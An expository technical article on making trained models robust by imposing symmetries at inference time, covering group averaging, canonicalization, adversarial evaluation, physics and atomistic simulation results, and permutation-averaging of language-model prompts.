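# Imposing invariance and equivariance at inference time to make models robust

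## What it means to impose a symmetry when a model runs

A model is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output the same, and equivariant if the output changes in a matching way. Many tasks call for one or the other. For example, turning a photograph on its side does not change what it shows, and renumbering the nodes of a graph does not change the graph. Trained models often lack the symmetries of their tasks, so they give different answers to inputs that should count as the same. Engineers usually address this through the model's design or training data. The alternative is to leave the trained model unchanged and impose the symmetry at inference time, each time the model runs on a new input.

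The mathematics starts with a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. For example, the four rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called C4. Two 90-degree turns make a 180-degree turn, and a 270-degree turn undoes a 90-degree turn. The orbit of an image is the set of images the group can produce from it. A photograph of a dog has an orbit of four images, and starting from any of them gives the same orbit. A plain plus sign looks the same after every quarter-turn, so its orbit has only one member.

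Suppose a classifier f takes the photograph x and returns a label. The label should be "dog" for every rotation g of the photograph. This property is called invariance, written f(gx) = f(x). A segmenter marks which pixels belong to the dog, and its output is itself an image, called a mask. Rotating the photograph should rotate the mask in the same way. This property is called equivariance, written f(gx) = g f(x). Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) use the same two tasks to distinguish the properties in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. The g on the right-hand side acts on outputs, so it can be a different operation from the g on the left. Rotation doesn't affect labels, so for a classifier the g on the right does nothing and equivariance reduces to invariance.

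One can also write the equation as g⁻¹f(gx) = f(x), where g⁻¹ undoes g. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines equivariance in this form. To test a segmenter this way, one can rotate the image, run the segmenter, rotate the mask back, and compare it with the mask for the original image.

C4 is an easy case because it has only four rotations, and each moves pixels exactly onto other pixels. Other groups are much larger. A graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ renumberings (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026, *Test-Time Symmetrization*), and rotations by arbitrary angles form an infinite group. Some common transformations do not form a group. Cropping discards information, so it can't be undone. Rotations of up to 30 degrees are not a group either, because two rotations of 20 degrees make one of 40. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the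 Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, met this problem when they let an attacker rotate images by up to 30 degrees and defended with random rotations of up to 15. The classifier could then receive images rotated by 45 degrees, well outside the 30-degree range.

### Where a symmetry can enter

The strictest way to impose a symmetry is to build it into the architecture. An ordinary convolutional network slides its filters across the whole image, which makes its filtering layers equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) shows that applying a filter to a turned image gives the same result as applying the inversely turned filter to the original image and then turning the output. A single filter's output on a turned image is therefore generally not a turned copy of its output on the original. A set containing all the turned copies of the filter is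 equivariant, because turning the image only turns and reorders the set's outputs. For C4 this means using four copies of every filter, as *On the effectiveness of Rotation-Equivariance in U-Net* (2024) describes for segmentation networks.

Such a network has the symmetry whatever data it trains on. However, someone has to design it for the specific transformation and train it from scratch, as Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* that these networks are harder to implement and scale, and too rigid where a symmetry holds only approximately. They cite AlphaFold 3, a model of molecular structure, as an example of the field moving away from strict designs. It dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold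 2 in favour of training on transformed data.

The second route, data augmentation, adds rotated copies of the images to the training set, with the same label for a classifier and a correspondingly rotated mask for a segmenter. It works with any network and also covers changes that no group describes, such as elastic distortions and crops. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this advantage while arguing for symmetric architectures. But the model learns the symmetry from a finite number of examples, so the symmetry is only approximate, and nothing in the network enforces it. Whoever deploys the model also needs suitable training data and enough computing power to retrain it. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) notes that heavy computation or non-public data can make this infeasible.

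Singhal and colleagues object that both approaches "hard-wire" the invariance, so someone must know at training time which transformations will matter later.

Imposing the symmetry at inference postpones that decision. The deployer wraps extra steps around a finished model and needs neither its training data nor a new design. The simplest methods do not even require access to the parameters. Tahmasebi and Weber, for instance, use only forward passes, that is, ordinary runs of a frozen model. The deployer must still know the right group, have code that applies each transformation and undoes it in the output where necessary, and run additional computation on every input. Unlike training, this computation recurs for as long as the model is in service, and for a heavily used model it could easily exceed the computation used in training.

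### Four operations on a finished model

The most direct operation is group averaging, which runs the classifier on all four rotated copies of the photograph and averages the class scores. For the segmenter, each mask is rotated back before averaging. Every member of an orbit produces the same four copies, so the averaged class scores are the same whichever member is the input.

Canonicalization picks one member of the orbit, ideally the upright photograph, and runs the model only on that member. If the output is a mask, the method then turns it back to match the original input. Canonicalization usually chooses the member using an energy function, which gives low scores to typical-looking inputs. Under mild conditions, choosing the member with the lowest energy gives invariance. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) uses the term "test-time equivariance" for a variant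 that samples the inverse transformation from a probability distribution.

Mao and colleagues' method compares the network's internal features for an image with its features for transformed copies, after undoing the transformations in those features. It then searches for a small correction to the image's pixels that brings the features closer together, and the network predicts from the corrected image.

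MEMO, a method by Zhang and colleagues, adjusts all of a model's parameters using a single test input. It averages the model's predictions over randomly altered copies of the input, then updates the parameters by one small step that makes this average more confident. This favours parameters that give the same confident answer on every copy. The adjusted model then predicts on the original input.

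The last two operations need gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the pixels or parameters would alter the output, so they can't be used on a model available only through a commercial interface. They also only push the outputs towards agreement on the input at hand and stop after a fixed number of steps, whereas averaging over a whole orbit gives exact invariance. Canonicalization with C4 is exact if one scores all four turns and takes the best, unless two of them tie. With a continuous group, the search can settle on different versions for different starting points. Lindner and colleagues knowingly give up the formal guarantee because imperfect searches often work well enough.

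Test-time augmentation is a looser form of averaging, in which a practitioner averages predictions over a hand-picked set of transformed copies of the input. It does not guarantee invariance, because a rotated image may produce a different set of copies than the original does.

### When the symmetry is false

All four operations rely on the task having the symmetry, and some tasks do not have it. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. A classifier invariant under C4 must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

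*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a lower bound on error. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label. Its best choice is the label with the most probability in that orbit, and it then misclassifies every input there that has a different label. In one of the paper's small examples, an orbit contains two inputs with different labels, which occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, so no invariant classifier can have an error rate below 0.3. The two inputs could be a 6 and the same shape upside down. The proof assumes only that the classifier is invariant, so the bound applies to exact averaging and exact canonicalization as well as to special architectures. Neither a better underlying model nor more computation can bring the error below it.

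An upside-down 0 is still a 0, so Wang and colleagues call the symmetry correct for the 0 and incorrect for the 6. An upside-down 4 matches no digit that people write, so the transformation takes it outside the data distribution, a case they call extrinsic. This matters more for a frozen model than for one trained with the symmetry in place. Averaging over the orbit of a 4 includes predictions on shapes unlike anything in the training set, and there is little reason to trust those predictions. Canonicalization at least tries to avoid such shapes.

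Every smaller group inside C4 contains the half-turn, except the one that does nothing, so shrinking the group doesn't help. King and colleagues prefer outputs that are stable under small rotations and sensitive to large ones. They want the same for predicting whether a tropical cyclone will rapidly intensify, where the storm's motion makes its orientation informative. Their approach gives up the exact guarantee, since small rotations do not form a group.

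### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers who use these methods say that they make models robust, and they mean at least three things by it.

One kind of robustness is maintaining accuracy under transformations inside the group, such as rotations of ordinary test images. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) measures this for C4 by averaging accuracy over all four rotations of every test image. An exactly invariant classifier has the same accuracy at every rotation, but that accuracy may be low. Singhal and colleagues warn that invariant predictions aren't necessarily correct, because canonicalization may select a version of the image that the model handles badly.

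Natural shifts occur when data are collected at a different time or under different conditions from the training data, for example with sensor noise or unusual lighting. Rotating a noisy photograph by a quarter-turn doesn't make it clean, so invariance under C4 doesn't guarantee robustness to these shifts. Methods such as MEMO rely on the looser assumption that a model is more likely to be right when its predictions are consistent and confident across altered copies of an input.

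Attackers can also alter a model's inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. In the usual setting, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x and keeps δ within a size limit ε so that people don't notice the change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a common limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all the values at once, in whatever pattern most harms the model's prediction.

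Such perturbations overlap very little with rotations. Even a small rotation usually changes many pixels by far more than the limit allows, although a person sees much the same picture, as Engstrom and colleagues note. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that no image in the CIFAR-10 test set stayed within the usual limits after scaling, rotation and shifting. Similarly, x + δ is almost never a rotated copy of x, so it has its own orbit. Invariance requires the model to give the same answer for all four rotations of x + δ, but that answer can be wrong.

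An attacker can also rotate or shift an image, and Engstrom and colleagues study attackers who search for the worst combination of the two. If a model is exactly invariant to a group containing every transformation the attacker can use, none of them will change its output. The case for symmetry is more speculative against pixel perturbations. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) starts from the intuition that adversarial perturbations often violate known symmetries or push an image away from natural data. If so, disagreement between a model's outputs on rotated copies of an image would be a sign of an attack that a defence could use. This intuition is a guess about how attacks behave and does not follow from the definitions of invariance and equivariance.

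### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unmodified inputs. Robust accuracy is the share on inputs that an attacker has changed. In the strict sense, an image counts as robust only if the model is right for every permitted perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and count the images on which it fails. An attack may fail only because it is weak, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that such a figure can create a false sense of security.

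Defences that do extra work at inference are especially likely to seem more robust than they are. Standard attacks follow the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels. If the defence runs dozens of optimisation steps or makes a random choice before the prediction, that gradient can vanish, explode or become too noisy to follow. The attack then fails for reasons unrelated to robustness, and an attacker who understands the defence can often repair it. If a step blocks gradients, the attacker computes them using a simple approximation of that step, often by treating it as if it did nothing. If a step is random, the attacker averages over many runs. To attack group averaging, the attacker looks for one perturbation that spoils the average over all four rotated copies, regardless of its effect on any single copy.

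Adaptive attackers can also target the criterion the defence relies on. Mao and colleagues consider an attacker who looks for a perturbation that causes an error while keeping the transformed copies in agreement, which leaves their repair step little to correct. They argue that these two goals conflict, since effort spent on preserving agreement is no longer available for causing the error. The argument is plausible, but how much the goals conflict depends on the network and the attacker's ingenuity, and only strong attacks can settle the question. Vassilev and colleagues ask for such adaptive attacks in every evaluation, citing the field's history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger ones.

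Croce and colleagues give the attacker the model's parameters and full knowledge of the inference-time procedure, withholding only the state of the random number generator. They also compare each defence with its static model, which is the same network run normally. This comparison separates the effect of the defence from the effect of training, which had already made many of the networks resistant to attack.

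## Averaging a physics model's predictions over known symmetries

Physical laws often have exactly known symmetries. For example, a fluid in a square box with no preferred direction obeys the same equations after the box is rotated by 90 degrees, so rotating the starting state by 90 degrees should rotate a model's predicted flow by 90 degrees too. Physics is a favourable first test for group averaging because the user knows the symmetry group and how to undo each transformation in the output. For squared error, one can also calculate exactly how much averaging reduces the error.

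### The averaged model and its error

For a finite group G with |G| members, the averaged model Qf is

(Qf)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹f(gx),

where the sum runs over every g in G. Replacing x with hx only reorders the copies, and the undoing step then leaves one factor of h over, so (Qf)(hx) = h(Qf)(x) and the averaged model is exactly equivariant. For a continuous group, such as the rotations of a molecule, an integral over the uniform distribution on the group replaces the sum, and in practice one averages over a sample.

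To find the error, take one orbit and suppose the true answer y is the same for all its members once the transformation is undone. Write p_g for the prediction g⁻¹f(gx) and p̄ for the mean of these predictions. Each error has two parts:

p_g − y = (p̄ − y) + (p_g − p̄).

Now square both sides and average over the group. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

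mean of (p_g − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + mean of (p_g − p̄)².

If every member of the orbit is equally likely as an input, the left side is the original model's expected squared error on that orbit. The first term on the right is the averaged model's error, and the second is the spread of the predictions over the orbit. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves the general version, which covers vector outputs, continuous groups and noisy measurements. Under these assumptions, averaging never increases the expected squared error, and it lowers the error whenever the model breaks the symmetry.

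Suppose a model estimates the total energy of a fluid, which stays the same when the fluid is rotated. The true value is 4, and the model predicts 3, 5, 4 and 8 for the four quarter-turns of the input. The squared errors are 1, 1, 0 and 16, with a mean of 4.5. The average prediction is 5, which has a squared error of 1. The predictions differ from their average by −2, 0, −1 and 3, so their mean squared spread is 3.5. The mean squared error of 4.5 is the sum of this spread and the squared error of the average prediction.

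The remaining error of 1 is due to bias. The four predictions are too high on average, and averaging them can't correct that. If every prediction were 2 higher, the spread would still be 3.5, but the averaged model's squared error would be 9.

The assumption about the inputs matters just as much. Suppose the fluid always arrives in the third orientation, where the model correctly predicts 4. Averaging adds predictions for three orientations that never occur, which raises the squared error from 0 to 1. This is a realistic danger because a model trained on data with a preferred orientation will usually be most accurate at that orientation.

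The guarantee also depends on the error measure. Suppose a classifier is right on one of four rotations of an image and strongly favours the same wrong label on the other three. Averaging its scores over all four can reduce its accuracy on them from 25% to zero. A smaller average error also doesn't establish how large a perturbation an attacker would need.

### Simulated fluids and chemical reactions

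Foit, Hogg and Villar (2025), in *Group Averaging for Physics Applications*, tested the operator on published models of differential equations from The Well, a public collection of physics simulations and neural networks that imitate them. Each network predicts the next snapshot of a simulation from a few recent ones, then treats its prediction as the newest snapshot and repeats the step to produce a rollout. Foit and colleagues used a convolutional network called CNextU-Net, trained separately for each kind of simulation, and changed only how they ran it.

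The shape of the simulated region determines the symmetry group. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations and four reflections, which form the group D4. A rectangle has only four, which form D2. If the boundaries are periodic, so that whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other, the physics also stays the same under shifts of any size. Undoing a rotation of a velocity field requires rotating the vector at each grid point as well as moving it back to its original position.

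Versions of this study report different maximum gains. The full 2025 paper reports 37%, while the NeurIPS abstract for *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* reports 47%. The newest version, *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (Zhou, Foit and colleagues, 2026), repeats the 2025 results table and states no maximum. The figures here come from that table. Its largest reduction in error is about 44%, from 0.063 to 0.035, for the first predicted step of one simulation. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting the spatial mean everywhere.

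The errors below are sums over the first 15 predicted steps.

| Simulation | Original model | Average over turns and reflections | One random shift per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active matter (self-propelled rods in a fluid) | 10.81 | 7.01 | 9.28 |
| Gray–Scott (two reacting chemicals) | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| Rayleigh–Bénard (convection between hot and cold layers) | 4.25 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Turbulent radiative layer (cold gas moving through hot gas) | 7.83 | not used | 7.81 |

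For active matter, averaging over D4 makes a practical difference. It reduces the original model's error at the tenth step from 0.94, where predictions are nearly useless, to 0.59. But it requires running the model eight times at every step, which is a real drawback for a network meant to be faster than the simulation it approximates.

The last column is more surprising, since a single random shift takes no extra compute and involves no averaging. By the identity, a randomly chosen member of an orbit has the same expected squared error as the original input, so one shift should not improve a single prediction. The first step is consistent with this, as the error for active matter goes from 0.063 to 0.066. The benefit appears only later in the rollout, where the identity no longer applies because the model's inputs are its own outputs. A likely explanation is that some of the model's errors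 are tied to fixed places on the grid, and a new shift at each step keeps them from accumulating there.

For the turbulent layer, a single shift raised the first-step error from 0.142 to 0.171. Averaging over eight shifts brought it back down to 0.144 and cut the total error over 15 steps to 6.91. These results come from only nine test simulations, so they may be partly due to chance.

Foit and colleagues left reflections out of the averaging for the turbulent layer because the gas in the training data moves mainly in one direction. The governing equations have reflection symmetry, but the data the model learned from do not. In a shear flow dataset, the initial conditions break the symmetry in a similar way, and averaging brought no improvement. Anyone who uses averaging should therefore check both the inputs and the equations for the symmetry.

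Averaging can also blur sharp features, according to the conference abstract. If the predictions from two rotated copies place the edge of a cloud in slightly different positions, their average has a soft edge that appears in neither prediction. This blurring can lower the squared error while making the picture less realistic. The abstract suggests trying Wasserstein barycentres, a type of average that moves shapes towards each other instead of mixing their pixel values.

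### Symmetries without a uniform average

Some physical symmetries do not allow this kind of averaging. Zhou and colleagues give the example of predicting the drag on a body from its diameter and the density and speed of the fluid. A change of units rescales all these numbers, and the predicted force should rescale to match. But the scale factors can be any positive numbers, and no uniform probability distribution covers them all. The Lorentz group of special relativity, which includes changes between observers moving at different speeds, also has no uniform probability distribution. Mathematicians call such groups non-compact.

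Besides the missing average, another difficulty is that extreme rescalings move an input far outside the training data, where the model's predictions are worthless. No realistic data distribution can be invariant under all of them, either. Zhou and colleagues tried three substitutes, including the Weyl unitary trick and frame averaging. The Weyl trick extends the model to complex numbers, which may be impossible for a network with ordinary activation functions, and averages over a related compact group. Frame averaging moves each input to a small set of standard versions and averages over those. Neither method consistently improved predictions except on test data unlike the training data, where errors fell by orders of magnitude. The Weyl trick also helped when training data were scarce.

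The third substitute is to find the symmetric function closest to the model on the actual data. This keeps the guarantee on squared error and improved results, but it requires solving an optimisation problem first. Models trained from the start on invariant quantities matched or beat it. For these groups, imposing the symmetry afterwards is therefore mainly useful when retraining isn't possible.

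### How much symmetry a model learns by itself

The gain from averaging equals the spread, so it depends on how badly the trained model breaks the symmetry. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate this for linear regression. They fit a linear model with d inputs to n noisy examples by least squares, where the true relationship is invariant and the inputs follow a normal distribution that looks the same in every direction. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging the fitted model lowers its expected squared error by

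σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and dim A is the number of independent ways in which the model's weights can break the symmetry. If d = 10, n = 31 and the true answer is the same for every reordering of the inputs, all ten true weights must be equal, so dim A is 9 and the gain is 0.45σ². With the same d and n, if the only symmetry is a change of sign in one input, dim A is 1 and the gain is 0.05σ². The gain is strictly positive for any finite amount of noisy data, which is the benefit named in the paper's title. It shrinks as n grows because the fit gets closer to the symmetric answer even without averaging.

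Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested how much training data a neural network saves by using a known symmetry. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and the label alternates between 0 and 1 around the ring, like n petals with gaps between them, so a rotation by 360/n degrees leaves every label unchanged. Adly trained small networks of identical size and recorded how many examples each type needed before at least three of five training runs reached 80% accuracy. One type averaged its scores over the n rotations that preserve the labels, in both training and testing. With 12 petals, it needed 400 examples, while an ordinary network needed 6,400.

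A control network also averaged over n rotations, but at 0.7 times the correct spacing. With four petals, its rotations were 0, 63, 126 and 189 degrees, so it averaged scores from places with different labels. Adly calls this control "wrong-group", although these angles do not form a group. As the number of petals grew, this network's need for data rose even faster than the ordinary network's. Adly concludes that a wrong constraint is worse than none and presents this as the study's most secure finding.

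The statistics support a weaker claim, that the wrong rotations do worse than the right ones, since the confidence interval for that comparison excludes zero. For the wrong rotations against no constraint, the estimate is −0.77 (negative values mean harm), with an interval from −1.93 to +1.48. One would still expect harm, because Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound on error for false symmetries. Even the size of the correct rotations' advantage is uncertain, and Adly's more conservative interval for it includes zero.

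Another control was trained on all the rotated copies but ran only once on each test point. In a repeat of the experiment, it needed 3,200 examples to reach the target with three petals, while the equivariant network needed 50. With four or more petals, the control never reached the target. When Adly averaged the control's test predictions over the orbit, its accuracy was identical to the equivariant network's after every pass through the data.

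This match is almost guaranteed by definition. The augmented network was trained on the average of its scores over the rotated copies, which is also how the equivariant network trains. With the same starting weights and data, the two end up with the same parameters, and averaging at test time makes them the same function. The augmented network failed without averaging because the loss penalised errors only in the mean score, so the score for any single copy could be badly wrong. Data augmentation usually computes a separate loss for each copy, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well ordinary augmentation works.

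The match does not extend to every equivariant network either, as Adly points out. Group-equivariant convolutional networks keep the symmetry in their inner layers, and averaging the final output of an ordinary network does not recreate those layers. Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem compares a fitted model with its own average. It does not involve an augmented model, although Adly describes it as separating equivariant models from augmented ones. Adly's augmented network already has its outputs averaged, so there is no gap between it and its average, and the two results are compatible.

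### Atoms and molecules

Simulations of atoms offer a harder test, because some of the best models learn rotations from large amounts of augmented data. An interatomic potential gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces follow from the energy. The energy should be invariant under rotation and the forces equivariant. Many machine-learned potentials have these symmetries built in, but the Point-Edge Transformer (PET) learns them by training on randomly rotated structures.

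Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, explain why this is feasible. They roughly estimate that about 20,000 orientations cover the rotations of an atom's surroundings finely enough for learning. But 30 neighbouring atoms can be ordered in 30 factorial ways, more than 10³², so PET has symmetry under reordering built in.

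Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, tested an earlier PET model on water, comparing its predictions with and without averaging over grids of 18 to 150 rotations. In liquid water, the kind of system the model was trained on, averaging made no measurable difference to the structure or to how fast the molecules moved. On a single molecule in a vacuum, which was unlike the training data, the unaveraged model exerted a twisting force that has no physical source, and the molecule's axis of rotation slowly drifted. Averaging greatly slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Langer and colleagues also found that long simulations can be improved by rotating the system at random before each step, which takes little extra compute and keeps any direction from being favoured over time.

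Bigi and colleagues scaled PET up to 730 million parameters and matched the best equivariant models on a standard materials benchmark, partly by averaging the model's predictions over a grid of rotations. The averaging cut the error in relaxed crystal structures, which the model has adjusted to a nearby energy minimum, from 0.070 to 0.060. It raised accuracy in identifying stable materials only from 97.5% to 97.7% and left the score for atomic vibrations unchanged at 0.119.

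The effect was much larger on a variant that predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy. Bigi and colleagues relaxed about 257,000 crystals and checked how many kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 ångström. Averaging raised the share from 16% to 77%.

Their titanium example shows a limit of averaging over a grid of rotations. At low temperature, one cubic arrangement of titanium atoms is unstable, but the forces on its atoms balance exactly. An equivariant model predicts zero net force, so the crystal keeps this arrangement. PET's small directional errors disturb the balance, and the crystal collapses into a more stable form. Averaging over the grid reduces these errors but doesn't remove them, so the collapse still happens, only later. Exact balance requires averaging over the crystal's own symmetries instead, which Bigi and colleagues suggest doing when they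 are known. Whether exact balance is desirable depends on the purpose, since the real metal doesn't keep this arrangement at low temperature either.

Reflections are easier to average over, because the group has only two members. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1 for equivariance in its tests, while PET and two other families that learn the symmetry scored close to zero. Several models also broke mirror symmetry in their stress predictions. Averaging such a model's predictions for a structure and its mirror image fixes this but doubles the compute. PET's near-zero score is compatible with its good benchmark results, because a model can fail a strict test of symmetry by an amount that hardly affects its accuracy.

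The bias that survives averaging also appears in practice. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) used PET to predict how 7,184 molecules absorb and scatter light. Most of the predicted spectra were very good. They ran the model on 24 random orientations of each molecule with a poor prediction, and found that these predictions depended much more on orientation than the good ones did. Despite this, averaging clearly improved the prediction for only one molecule, 4-bromobenzaldehyde, whose match with the reference spectrum rose from 0.89 to 0.96. For another, the match ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation, and the averaged spectrum was no closer to the reference.

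Abbott and colleagues trace most of the failures to chemistry that is rare in the training data. The model has not learned these molecules well, so its predictions are wrong in every orientation and also vary between orientations. This variation is still a useful warning sign of error. Among the poor infrared spectra, the worst-predicted strong peak was one of the three most sensitive to orientation in 44 of 61 cases, compared with about 14 expected by chance. They expect any further gain to require averaging several independently trained models, whose errors differ in more than orientation.

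## Asking a language model the same question in equivalent forms

Many questions for language models also have exact symmetries. Renumbering the nodes of a graph doesn't change how many edges it has, and reordering the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change which one is right, but the models' answers often change. Tahmasebi and Weber measured this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with random sampling switched off so that only the form of the prompt could affect the answer. When the model counted the edges of graphs with 24 nodes, its answer varied across 16 equivalent versions for 94% of the graphs. Another task gave ten comparisons between the heights of 11 people and asked who was tallest. Reordering the comparisons changed the answer in 89% of the problems. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 25.6% of the answers changed under some order of the four options.

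Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found the same weakness in ten decision models. These models score a list of options in a single run, for example to choose an agent's next action, and other software often acts on the result without human review. Liu and colleagues measured how often a model was right in every order they tried. For OpenAI's Decisions API, this rate was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151. Part of the drop occurs because the test uses as many orders as there are options, so the model has 151 chances to make a mistake instead of 4.

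The order of the options seems to matter mainly for choosing among the few that a model already ranks highest, according to *Consider, Then Choose* (2026).

### Why sampling one prompt again is not enough

Tahmasebi and Weber's remedy, test-time symmetrization, runs the frozen model on random rewritings of a question, translates the answers back where necessary, and combines them by averaging or voting. This is the group averaging used for physics models, but a language model usually samples its words at random, so even a single prompt can produce different reasoning and different answers. Self-consistency, a popular method, exploits this by running one prompt many times and taking a majority vote. Someone limited to 16 runs therefore has to choose between sampling one version 16 times and sampling 16 versions once each.

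Tahmasebi and Weber prove that repeated sampling can't replace rewriting in general. For example, two models answering a yes-or-no question could both give "yes" and "no" a score of zero on the original prompt, whatever reasoning they sample. On every other version of the question, the first model gives "yes" a score of 1 and the second gives "no" a score of 1. The average over the orbit then favours "yes" for the first model and "no" for the second, but sampling only the original prompt can't distinguish them. If the two models are equally likely, any guess about the orbit's answer based on those samples is wrong at least half the time, however many are drawn.

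This proof concerns the answer favoured across the orbit, which may be wrong. It also relies on models built so that their outputs on the original prompt give no information about that answer. Real models usually behave similarly on different versions of a question, so only experiments can show how much repeated sampling misses.

### How many rewritings are enough

A graph with 20 nodes has 20! renumberings, far too many to run. Tahmasebi and Weber therefore draw a random set S of rewritings and compare its average with the full one. They measure the error relative to that of a single run. A relative error of 0.5 means that the sampled average is typically half as far from the full average as one run would be. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, the relative error is at most

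(8/3) √( log(|G|/δ) / |S| ),

where log is the natural logarithm.

For the 20-node graph with δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 20! is 42.34 and the logarithm of 1/0.05 is 3.00, which add up to 45.33. A relative error of 0.5 then requires

|S| = (8/3)² × 45.33 / 0.5² ≈ 1,290.

That is tiny compared with 20!, but far too many for most uses. If the prompt lists 35 edges whose order may also change, the group becomes 35! times larger and the requirement rises to about 3,900.

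In practice, far fewer rewritings are enough. Tahmasebi and Weber measured the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer, on graphs with 8 to 32 nodes, and found a relative error close to 1/√|S| throughout, where |S| is the number of rewritings. At that rate, four rewritings reduce the error to 0.5, whatever the size of the graph. This is the usual rate for an average of independent random draws, and it does not depend on the size of the group.

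The gap exists because the theorem guarantees much more than most users need. A single set S, drawn once, has to work for every possible model and every way of combining its answers.

In the worst case, averaging a model's answers over the rewritings in S has no effect. Suppose a prompt contains three height comparisons, each of which can be written as "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A", so that the prompt has eight versions. Suppose also that S contains two rewritings, one that flips the first two comparisons and one that flips the third. If the model's answer depends only on whether the number of "shorter" statements among the first two comparisons is odd or even, neither rewriting changes the answer, and averaging leaves it as it was. With n comparisons, for any set of fewer than n rewritings, there is a possible model whose answer varies between versions of the prompt but stays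 the same under every rewriting in the set. A guarantee that holds for every model therefore needs at least n rewritings, where n is the base-2 logarithm of the number of versions.

Two versions of a question lead to different samples of the orbit, so their averages can differ, which can't happen with full averaging. The theorem bounds this difference on average over starting versions, not for each one.

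### From scores to wrong answers

A score close to the full average can still give the wrong answer. Tahmasebi and Weber bound the error rate R_S of the sampled method by three terms:

R_S ≤ R_G + P(Δ ≤ t) + (128 / 9t²) · (log(|G|/δ) / |S|) · V.

R_G is the error rate after averaging over the whole orbit, and using more rewritings does not reduce it. Δ is the gap between the two highest averaged scores on a question. The second term is the share of questions where this gap is at most t, so that a small error could change which answer scores highest. The third term accounts for the error from averaging over a sample of the orbit. V is the mean squared spread of the scores over the orbit, the same kind of quantity that determined the gain for physics models. The threshold t can be any positive number, and raising it shrinks the third term but enlarges the second.

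This bound on the error rate helps separate the causes of error, but it doesn't predict accuracy at realistic budgets. For a 20-node graph with 16 rewritings, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.5, the third term is about 161 times V, so the bound exceeds 100% unless V is below about 0.006.

### Results with 16 runs per question

Tahmasebi and Weber tested four open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the edges of a random graph and posed one of seven tasks, such as counting edges, finding the degree of a node (its number of neighbours) or detecting a cycle. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the results, including the height problem.

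| Model and task | One run | 16 runs of one version | One run of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, counting edges, 24 nodes | 42 | 81 | 92 |
| Phi-4-mini, counting edges, 16 nodes | 71 | 89 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, node degree, 12 nodes | 78 | 82 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, node degree, 24 nodes | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tallest of 11 people | 51 | 79 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cycle detection, 8 nodes | 76 | 69 | 65 |

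Rewriting was significantly better than repeated sampling in 24 of the 98 combinations of model, graph task and graph size, and significantly worse in 3. Chance would produce about five significant differences, split between the two directions, so the advantage is real, but it is concentrated in a minority of the tasks. In 60 of the combinations, the model changed its answer on more than half the graphs and was right more than 40% of the time in a single run. These 60 include 20 of the 24 significant gains, but their mean gain is only 2.1 points. The mean gain in the other 38 is zero.

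When a model counts edges in graphs with 24 nodes, most of the benefit comes from the first few rewritings of the question. Running four versions four times each gave 91.2% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for 16 runs of one version and 93.0% for 16 versions. This fits the measured error rate, which falls by half with four rewritings.

Voting works well on this task because wrong counts tend to differ from one another, while correct ones agree. Only 6% of the graphs had a correct answer in all 16 versions, but 93% had one in at least one version, and the vote gave the correct answer for nearly all of those. For node degree, the model also answered most graphs correctly in at least one version, but on a typical graph only a minority of versions were right and the vote gave a wrong answer.

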